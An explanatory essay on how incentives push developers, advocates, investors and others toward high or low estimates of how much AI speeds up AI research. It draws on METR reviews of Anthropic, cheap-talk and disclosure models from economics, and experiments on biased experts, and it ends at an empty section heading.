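# Incentives that push outside observers toward alarming or reassuring views of AI progress

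## What outside observers try to judge, and how a motive can change the answer

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, use those models to help build the next ones. If the models help enough, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. Regulators, investors, journalists and independent researchers therefore try to estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Few of them can observe this directly, because most of the research happens inside a few companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Most people who publish estimates, inside or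 outside the companies, stand to gain from a particular answer.

A high estimate puts AI progress toward the fast end of what the evidence allows, and a low estimate puts it toward the slow end. A high estimate is not necessarily alarming, because the same number can worry a regulator and please an investor.

### The share of work, self-reported uplift and the research speed-up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and preparing data), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over some or all of each activity. In public debate, people describe AI's contribution with three different quantities and often treat them as one.

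The share of work done by AI measures output, and observers cannot infer from it how much faster the work gets done. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. If a researcher spends one day in five writing code and AI then writes all of it instantly, AI's share of the code is 100%, but the researcher finishes five days' work in four, a speed increase of only 25%.

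Self-reported uplift is how much more productive workers say AI makes them. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The polls became public through METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and checks developers' claims about them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to models and free usage, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff put little effort into them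 and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and had cited its own previous research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. AI may cause only part of this speed-up, since developers also add chips, staff and data, so AI's share must be estimated separately. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress."

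Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in her own name, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of AI progress can require tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for uncertainty, including about how much of the acceleration AI causes, and uses a range of about 2 to 3 times.

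Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard formula in economics, with equal weight on each:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the acceleration. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so this multiple must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks it may need to be about 10 after several months of acceleration, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

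A twelvefold uplift reported by staff and a twofold research speed-up can therefore both be true of one company. If they are, anyone who quotes the staff figure as the speed of AI progress overstates it sixfold. Cotra remarks that her 10 fits well with the staff's 12, but this is weak support for either number. The square root is an assumption, and if chip supply is the main limit on experiments, a tenfold gain in labour would produce much less than a doubling.

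### Why outsiders cannot check

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

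The supporting data are private too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey whose results the company only summarised. Anthropic later gave METR much wider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the research speed-up at around a factor of two, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

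Even with full access, observers would lack an agreed measure. Two are in common use:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many standard tests into a single scale, so that observers can compare models of different dates. Anthropic keeps an internal version.
- A task time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

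METR's time horizon and Anthropic's index both depend on choices that change the result. In late 2025, METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Newer models have surpassed those figures, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on the chosen success rate. Infobae reported that Anthropic's index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also reported METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

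Some observers use indirect signs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at the revenue of leading AI companies, which depends on prices and customers as well as on research. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics, including how researchers use their time and the share of spending that goes to capital, and argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. They also expect some of the metrics to be shared only with a small group of auditors and officials because they are commercially sensitive.

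### A threshold that depends on the estimate

A safety threshold is a capability level at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. In the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

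- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, computing power or general productivity.
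- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI contributes a great deal but other sources of progress decline enough that the overall rate stays flat. Progress in that case might still be far faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

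If a model crosses this line, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on it. If the company also has a clear lead over competitors, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Yet the available measurement is too imprecise to distinguish a speed-up just under two from one just over it. Anthropic's index gives an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Deciding whether a model has crossed the line therefore requires judgement, and people can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, says it is plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it.

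### Four routes from a motive to an error

Incentive bias is a systematic lean in a judgement or report toward the answer that benefits the person giving it. It can arise even when every statement is true and everyone involved is sincere.

Someone can shade a report by stating a slightly more convenient view than the one they hold, whether by rounding, choosing a softer word or leaving out a doubt. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two in a confidential version and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Shading would look like this, but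 an author with nothing at stake might have shortened the sentence in the same way.

**Selective disclosure** means publishing true evidence that favours one conclusion and withholding the rest. A company that wanted to impress customers could advertise its model's 50% time horizon, and one that wanted to calm a regulator could cite the 80% figure. Both figures could be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the selection. The reader needs to know what was withheld, though there may be good reasons for withholding it. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but outsiders still cannot tell which conclusion the missing evidence supports.

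Incentives can change what people believe, because people tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence and to stop looking once they have an answer that suits them. An engineer whose shares rise with the company's prospects may sincerely overrate the tools she helped to build, and a critic who has spent years calling those tools overrated may sincerely dismiss a good result. Penalties for lying don't correct either error, because both people believe what they say.

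The selection of who studies a subject can bias a survey of specialists even if nobody changes an opinion or hides a fact. Suppose ten researchers' honest estimates of the speed-up run in even steps from 1.1 to 2.9, with an average of 2.0. If only those with estimates above 2 think the question is worth specializing in, the five who remain average 2.5. A survey of these specialists would be too high if the original average was right. Employers, donors and journalists can add to the effect by choosing whom to hire, fund and quote. Selection can also have the opposite effect, for instance if a company loses the employees who worry most about its speed.

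Honest disagreement can produce the same spread of answers. A motive has changed a person's judgement only if they would have judged differently had the rewards pointed the other way. Nobody can check this for a single statement, but one can check whether many people's errors tend to favour their interests. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If METR's later estimate is about right, these expectations were too low, whereas a wish to raise the alarm would have pushed them too high. NDTV reported that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about the Anthropic evidence, although they worked for the same organisation and had studied the same company.

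### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A person who profits from a claim may still be right. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both sides of this debate, since some people gain from fast progress and others from slow progress, and progress cannot be neither. What a motive changes is how much the claim is worth as evidence. The usual rule for revising a probability makes this exact:

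odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if progress is fast ÷ chance of the claim if progress is slow)

Suppose an observer thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. An expert with no stake in the answer says "fast" 80% of the time when progress is fast and 20% of the time when it is slow, so hearing "fast" from her raises the observer's probability of fast progress from 50% to 80%. An expert who gains from high estimates says "fast" 95% of the time when progress is fast and 60% of the time when it is slow, so hearing "fast" from him raises the probability only to about 61%. Someone who would say "fast" whatever the facts leaves it at 50%, because his claim is not evidence for either fast or slow progress.

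A statement against interest, a claim that hurts the speaker's interests if believed, deserves extra weight. With the same numbers, the probability of fast progress falls to 20% if the disinterested expert says "slow", and to about 11% if the expert who gains from high estimates says it. It is hard to know which answer is against the speaker's interest, because a developer may want a high estimate for its investors and a low one for its regulator.

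Readers do not need to discount evidence for its source's motives when they can examine it themselves. A published dataset or a valid calculation is equally good whoever produced it. Motives matter so much to estimates of the research speed-up because developers withhold much of the underlying evidence, so outsiders have to rely on someone's word.

| Party | What a high estimate can bring | What a low estimate can bring |
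|---|---|---|
| Developers | Investment, customers, recruits and political importance | Fewer safeguards, less regulation and less public alarm |
| Safety advocates | Attention, donations and urgency for new rules | A case that there is still time to act |
| Sceptics | Little, beyond cover if progress proves fast | Vindication, an audience and standing as a critic |
| Investors | Higher prices for shares they already hold | Cheaper entry, or profit on bets against the industry |
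| Security agencies | Budgets, authority and protection from blame for a missed danger | Less pressure to act and less risk of a costly false alarm |
| Rivals (competing companies and states) | Support for their own programmes, or for restrictions on the leader | A smaller apparent lead to explain to customers, backers or citizens |

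## Economic models of interested experts

To apply the probability rule, an observer must know how often an expert who gains from high estimates would say "fast" if progress were slow. Economists try to derive this from the expert's incentives. In their models, the expert chooses the report that serves him best, and the listener interprets it knowing his interest. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

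*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of these models into two groups. In cheap-talk models, the expert can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot verify it. In verifiable-disclosure models, the expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A developer's claim that its staff have become far more productive is close to cheap talk, whereas a test result that an evaluator has confirmed is verifiable evidence.

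### Why an interested expert can convey only rough categories

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, founded the study of cheap talk with a model of one informed sender and one listener. Its standard case has three parts:

- The truth, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the sender sees it.
- The listener chooses an action y and wants it to equal θ. Her loss is (y − θ)².
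- The sender wants the action to be θ + b, so his loss is (y − θ − b)². The number b is his bias, and the listener knows it.

Suppose b = 0.1. If the listener believed every report exactly, a sender who saw 0.3 would report 0.4. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would then add 0.2, and so on, until the listener could learn nothing from a precise number.

Rough categories can survive, because the sender then has to choose between a large exaggeration and none. Let him say only "low" or "high", with a boundary at a. A listener who hears "low" chooses the midpoint of the lower range, a/2, and one who hears "high" chooses the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. The sender will use the words honestly only if he is indifferent between them at the boundary, so the action he wants there must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

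a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If he sees less than 0.3, he prefers "low" because 0.15 is closer to what he wants, and if he sees more, he prefers "high". Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0 and the sender would say "high" whatever he saw, so his message conveys no information.

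Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, give the boundaries for any number of categories N as n/N − 2n(N − n)b, where n counts the boundaries from the bottom. The formula shows how quickly detail disappears as the bias grows:

| Bias b | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Listener's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
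| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The model can describe a developer reporting its research speed-up if 0 stands for a speed-up of 1 and 1 for a speed-up of 3. A bias of 0.1 then means the developer wants investors to believe the speed-up is 0.2 higher than it is. It can credibly tell them only whether the speed-up is below or above 1.6, and they will conclude that it is about 1.3 or 2.3. If the developer instead reports to a regulator and wants the speed-up to seem 0.2 lower than it is, the boundary moves to 2.4 and the regulator concludes that it is about 1.7 or 2.7. In either case, the developer would send the same message for a true speed-up of 1.9 as for one of 2.1, so neither audience could tell from that message whether the speed-up had passed 2, which is roughly Anthropic's safety threshold.

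The listener's choices are right on average despite the sender's bias. She chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average true value. But she loses detail, and this hurts the sender too. His average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if he could commit to reporting the exact truth. A developer with a modest bias therefore has a self-interested reason to want a trustworthy outside check.

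These results hold only if the listener knows the size and direction of the bias. Investors who underestimate a developer's wish to impress them will overestimate the speed-up. Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender knows the truth exactly, which no developer does, and that the two sides meet only once, so lying has no later consequences. The model also does not imply that any communication will occur, because it always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the sender says. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies errors in the proof that the rough categories form an equilibrium and gives a new proof of the same result.

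### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Developers usually have more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons asked whether a speaker is more believable in public or in private when two audiences will act on what he says.

In an example with invented numbers, progress is either fast or slow. If investors believe it is fast, the developer gains 5 if they are right but only 2 if they are wrong, because disappointed investors soon withdraw. If the regulator believes it is fast, new safeguards cost the developer 3 either way. In private, the developer would always tell investors "fast" and the regulator "slow", so neither should believe it. In public, it must tell both the same thing. Saying "fast" then brings a net gain of 2 if progress is fast but a net loss of 1 if it is slow, so the developer tells the truth. Both audiences can therefore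 believe a public statement even though neither could believe a private one, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

This result requires the balance between the two temptations to change with the truth, so opposite temptations alone are not enough. If the investors' belief were worth 5 to the developer even when it was wrong, the developer would say "fast" in public whatever the truth, and the statement would carry no information. A developer with much more to gain from investors than to lose from regulators does not become credible just because regulators are listening.

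An extra audience can also prevent honest communication. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that would be honest with investors but would always try to keep a potential competitor out of its market. If investors matter more to the firm, it tells the truth in public, and the competitor learns something too. If the competitor matters more, investors can no longer believe the firm's public statements. Similarly, a developer might tell a regulator the truth in a confidential report but not in one that investors or rivals could read.

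The speaker may prefer to reveal nothing. In another of their examples, a boss is deciding which of two employees to promote and wants to keep both. Both stay as long as each thinks she has a good chance, but if he reveals his choice, the loser leaves. A developer could have a similar reason to be vague if investors keep investing and regulators keep waiting as long as they hear nothing definite.

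The model has only two possible truths and two actions for each audience, and it leaves out reputation. It also covers only statements that have effects only through what people believe. Farrell and Gibbons contrast these with company accounts in the 1970s, when many firms kept an accounting method that raised both their reported profits and their taxes. The firms may have wanted to impress the stock market, but the tax followed directly from the reported figure, so the report was not cheap talk. A developer's announcement that it has crossed its own safety threshold is not cheap talk either, because it triggers obligations under the developer's policy.

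### When a second expert helps

An observer who distrusts one expert may consult another. Krishna and Morgan extended the model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn, each hearing the other. They found that the value of the second opinion depends on whether the two experts are biased in the same direction.

A second expert with the opposite bias always helps, provided that at least one of the two biases is not too extreme. Suppose a regulator first hears an expert who wants a low estimate of the speed-up and then one who wants an estimate 0.2 above the truth. She accepts the low-leaning expert's figure unless the high-leaning expert objects with one at least 0.4 higher, which she then accepts instead. If the true speed-up is 2.0 and the low-leaning expert says so, the high-leaning expert gains nothing by objecting, because he wants 2.2 and the lowest figure he could object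 with, 2.4, is as far from that as 2.0 is. But if the low-leaning expert says 1.9, the high-leaning expert can object with 2.3, which he prefers. The low-leaning expert would then end up with a higher estimate than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth.

This works only for speed-ups below 2.6, because above that an objection 0.4 higher would fall outside the range the regulator considers possible. Her average squared error is about 46 times smaller than if she consulted the high-leaning expert alone. The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth.

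If both experts lean the same way, the listener does best to consult only the less biased one. In an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, her average squared error is 0.0083 when she hears the less biased expert alone. When both experts' messages affect her choice, the error is at least 0.0247 in the equilibria that Krishna and Morgan compare, because the less biased expert sends less precise messages in response to the other. Applied literally, this means a second developer courting the same investors adds nothing to the first one's claims.

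That conclusion depends partly on Krishna and Morgan's assumption that both experts have identical, perfect information, which means a second expert can help only by changing what the other says. Real developers have different data, so a second one can also add facts. The conclusion also depends on how the listener makes decisions. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if they are as biased as the first or more so, and that the listener prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

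Two extremists reveal nothing, even if they oppose each other. An extremist is someone who wants the estimate moved by at least half the possible range, such as an expert who wants people to believe the speed-up is 3 whatever it really is. Public debates about AI often pair someone who always expects rapid progress with someone who never does, and in this model the audience learns nothing from such a debate. An opponent also helps only if they know enough to object. Most sceptics and safety advocates cannot see a developer's internal results, so they cannot constrain its claims as the model describes.

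### What silence reveals

Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that an expert who can withhold evidence but not falsify it may have to disclose everything. Suppose investors know that a developer has a verified measurement of its speed-up, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3. The developer wants them to believe the speed-up is as high as possible.

1. If investors assumed that a silent developer had an average result, 2.0, every developer with a better result would publish it.
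2. Only results below 2.0 would then remain unpublished, so investors would lower their estimate for silent developers to 1.5.
3. Developers with results between 1.5 and 2.0 would now publish too, and the estimate for the rest would fall to 1.25.
4. The process continues until only a developer with the lowest possible result has no reason to publish.

An audience should take a developer's silence as bad news, but what counts as bad news depends on the audience. A developer that wants to reassure a regulator would publish low results, so the regulator should take silence as a sign of a speed-up near 3. Investors could draw the opposite conclusion from the same silence.

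*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that the argument fails if the audience does not know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer has a measurement, and it cannot prove that it has none. Investors can no longer assume the worst of a silent developer, because it may have nothing to publish. In equilibrium they estimate a silent developer's speed-up at about 1.83. A developer with a result above 1.83 publishes it, and one with a lower result stays silent and looks the same to investors as a company that never measured. Selective disclosure therefore works even on investors who understand it, and it rewards companies for keeping their testing programmes secret.

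The argument can also fail if publishing harms the developer, for instance by helping competitors, as Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose investors know the measurement exists, but publishing it harms the developer as much as a fall of 0.4 in their estimate. A developer with a result of 1.8 does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with the equivalent of 1.4, and investors would assign a silent developer 1.4, the average of all results from 1 to 1.8. Any developer with a lower result stays silent. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. If the harm is real, a reader should not assume that the missing evidence is as unwelcome as it could be. But usually only the company knows how large the harm is, and it can overstate it.

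Both models treat evidence as a single number that the developer either publishes or withholds. A real developer can choose among dozens of tests, dates and success rates, and readers would have to know about all of them to interpret a missing result.

### Worst-case estimates

An expert may also give a high or low figure without trying to mislead anyone, because one kind of error would do more harm than the other. For this reason, a worst-case estimate is set near the most dangerous plausible value.

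Suppose an expert is unsure of the true speed-up and has to report one figure, r, on which someone will act. Each unit by which r falls short of the truth costs c_u, and each unit by which it exceeds the truth costs c_o. Let F(r) be the probability, in the expert's opinion, that the truth is below r. Raising r slightly saves c_u if the truth is higher, which has probability 1 − F(r), and costs c_o if the truth is lower, which has probability F(r). The expert should keep raising r until the two balance:

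c_u × [1 − F(r)] = c_o × F(r), which gives F(r) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If the two errors are equally bad, this fraction is one half and the best report is the median, which the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall below. If underestimates are nine times as bad as overestimates, the fraction is 0.9, so the expert should report a figure that the truth has a 10% chance of exceeding.

Take an invented example in which two experts have the same belief about the speed-up. It is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 2.0 and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.337. One expert advises an agency that would be caught unprepared if progress were faster than expected, so underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates. The other advises an agency that would waste scarce money on unnecessary precautions, so overestimates cost nine times as much. The 10%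 and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from its middle:

- The expert who fears underestimates reports 2.0 × e^(1.28 × 0.337), or about 3.1.
- The expert who fears overestimates reports 2.0 × e^(−1.28 × 0.337), or about 1.3.

The experts agree completely, and both reports are honest and right for their purpose. But a journalist who took the reports as best guesses would think the experts disagreed by more than a factor of two.

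The misreading gets worse when a report passes through several hands. If a minister's adviser takes 3.1 for a median and adds the same safety margin again, the figure becomes 4.7. Under the original belief, the chance of a speed-up that high is only about 1 in 200. An expert can prevent this by giving the median and the range along with the recommended planning figure, or by stating how much worse one error would be than the other.

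The same formula also describes incentive bias if the losses in it are the expert's own. An official who would lose her job for missing a danger but suffer nothing for a false alarm has a personal ratio far above nine to one, even if the public's ratio is close to even. Her estimate would look prudent while reflecting the risk to her job. Service estimates of Soviet missiles during the Cold War also raise the question of whose losses the estimators had in mind.

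A record of past errors may not show why a forecaster is biased. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that the usual statistical tests of rationality are unreliable if one kind of error is even slightly worse for the forecaster than the other, because they cannot distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one trying to avoid the worse error. So if an agency's estimates of AI progress turn out too high year after year, the cause could be poor judgement, self-interest or a defensible policy of caution. To tell which, one would need to know what the agency thought the estimates were for.

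### Reputation

Experts also care about how their forecasts affect their standing. This can make their forecasts more alike or more different, depending on what their employers and audiences reward.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model forecasters who all hold the same belief about the future. Their pay falls as their errors grow, but the forecaster who turns out to be right also wins publicity, shared with anyone who made the same forecast. If pay depends only on accuracy, everyone forecasts the average of the shared belief. If it depends only on publicity, forecasters spread out until the number making each forecast is proportional to its probability. With the lognormal belief above, ten forecasters in a hundred would then predict a speed-up of more than 3.1, although all hundred think this is unlikely.

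To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that a newsletter, *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, published between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters to need publicity most and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to need it least. Independent forecasters differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, and industrial corporations by 0.37. But the forecasters' industry explained only about a tenth of the variation in how far they were from the consensus, and the researchers could not observe motives directly. Independent forecasters may also have been more confident in their own methods, or people with unusual views may have chosen to work for themselves.

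In this model, the wish for publicity produces extreme forecasts in both directions, without favouring high estimates over low ones. If the shared belief is symmetric, the average forecast remains unbiased. An observer could therefore trust the average while distrusting the individual forecasts that attract the most attention.

The model requires someone to announce the right answer and name a winner, which happens every year for economic growth but not for the research speed-up. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desktop card index, which may suit this subject better. It holds that journalists keep calling people with reliably extreme views whether or not those people prove correct. A commentator could then build a career on always being alarmed or always unimpressed.

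Other experts benefit from agreeing with their peers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein model managers who want to appear able. Able managers tend to receive similar information because they all see part of the truth, while less able managers make unrelated errors. Agreement therefore suggests ability, and a shared mistake damages a manager's reputation less than one made alone. A manager may follow the others even when her own information favors a different choice.

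Imitation makes agreement much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each of five experts has a 70% chance of being right about whether progress is fast, and an observer begins with no opinion. If all five judge independently and say "fast", the probability that they are right is about 99%. If four just repeat the first expert's answer, it is still 70%. Laster and colleagues point out that a forecaster who revises her view because others know something she does not becomes more accurate, and that only imitation for the sake of appearances makes her less accurate. The two can look identical from outside. Neither model can predict whether a particular AI researcher gains more from standing out or from fitting in.

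## Experiments and statistical studies of experts with a known interest

In the previous section's models, a biased expert knows the truth and chooses how much of it to report. Researchers who study real people have found that an interest can also change what someone believes. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people an interest. Random assignment makes the groups similar beforehand, so a consistent difference between their later judgements must come from the interest they were assigned.

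### Mock litigants, forensic experts and debaters

In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues published an experiment based on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned 160 students to play the plaintiff or the defendant, gave everyone the same facts, and asked them to predict what a judge would award. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) report in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* that plaintiffs predicted $38,953 on average and defendants $24,426, even though the students earned a small reward for accuracy. The two groups' views of a fair settlement differed even more, at $37,028 and $19,318.

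The judge in the case had awarded $30,560, according to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), which reused the case. Both groups had therefore erred in their own favour. The midpoint of their predictions, about $31,700, was close to the award only because the two errors were similar in size.

The students' predictions seem to have been sincere. They gave them to the researchers, who rewarded accuracy, and those who disagreed most about what the judge would award lost money as a result. In the 1997 experiment, pairs of business students had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which counted toward their course grades. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in those that did not.

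This correlation does not prove that the bias prevented agreement, because stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to settle. A 1995 experiment by the same group addressed this problem by varying only when participants learned their role. As Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some learned it before they read the 27 pages of testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Babcock and her colleagues reported that 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles first, against 6% when they learned them later. They reasoned that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made.

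The size of this effect is doubtful. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning their role early again made participants less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the original effect with no effect favoured no effect. They still regard the replication as successful, because the direction was the same and because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the link between knowing their role and failing to settle. This fits the explanation in Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively.

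Students might be easier to sway than professionals. In American courts, psychologists and psychiatrists often testify about how likely a sex offender is to reoffend, and opposing experts tend to score the same offender in favour of the side that hired them. This may be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way, or because being hired changes the expert's opinion. To separate these explanations, Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk instruments, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They gave all the experts the same four case files and assigned the sides at random, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*.

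Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Other gaps were smaller, and Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias.

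In follow-up surveys, the experts knew that colleagues could favour the side that paid them but often thought themselves less vulnerable. In Babcock and colleagues' earlier mock lawsuits, participants who were warned about the bias likewise expected it in their opponents but not in themselves, and the warning did not reduce it.

The experiment does not rule out selection effects in real cases. Neal (2016) suggests that experts' existing attitudes may influence which side they agree to work for. If so, selection and the effect of being hired could push in the same direction, making the gap between opposing experts in court larger than either would produce alone.

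An expert who speaks for an organisation has to defend its position as well as judge the evidence. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating tournaments, where the organisers assign speakers to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Their 473 participants, from 58 countries, completed 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. Just before each debate, the researchers measured three things:

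- Debaters gave the probability that a factual statement was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the passport-free Schengen area did their country more harm than good.
- They estimated the chance that their side of the motion would do better in most of the parallel debates, leaving out their own.
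- They divided money between a neutral charity and one whose aims matched one side of the motion.

Debaters thought facts that helped their assigned side were more likely to be true, and they thought that side was more likely to win. The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation on two of the three measures, but the evidence from the third, charity choices, was weak. These effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, which may have used more divisive subjects or been published because their results were striking. The effects on the first two measures are still large given that the speakers had held their positions for only 15 minutes.

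An hour of debate did not bring the two sides' views noticeably closer, although speakers could afterward name more arguments for the opposing side. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as confident in their assigned position. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side scored higher, so sincere conviction may help an advocate.

Raising the reward for accuracy tenfold, from €5 to €50, made no statistically significant difference, but the rewards were small. Debaters lost a share of the prize equal to the square of their error. Someone who believed a statement was 50% likely but reported 60% lost 0.1², or 1%, of the expected prize. The larger reward therefore raised the cost of that distortion from 5 cents to 50 cents, and the researchers paid out on only a few randomly chosen answers. The result does not show how people would respond if a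 biased belief cost them a month's salary.

### Programmers who misjudged AI tools

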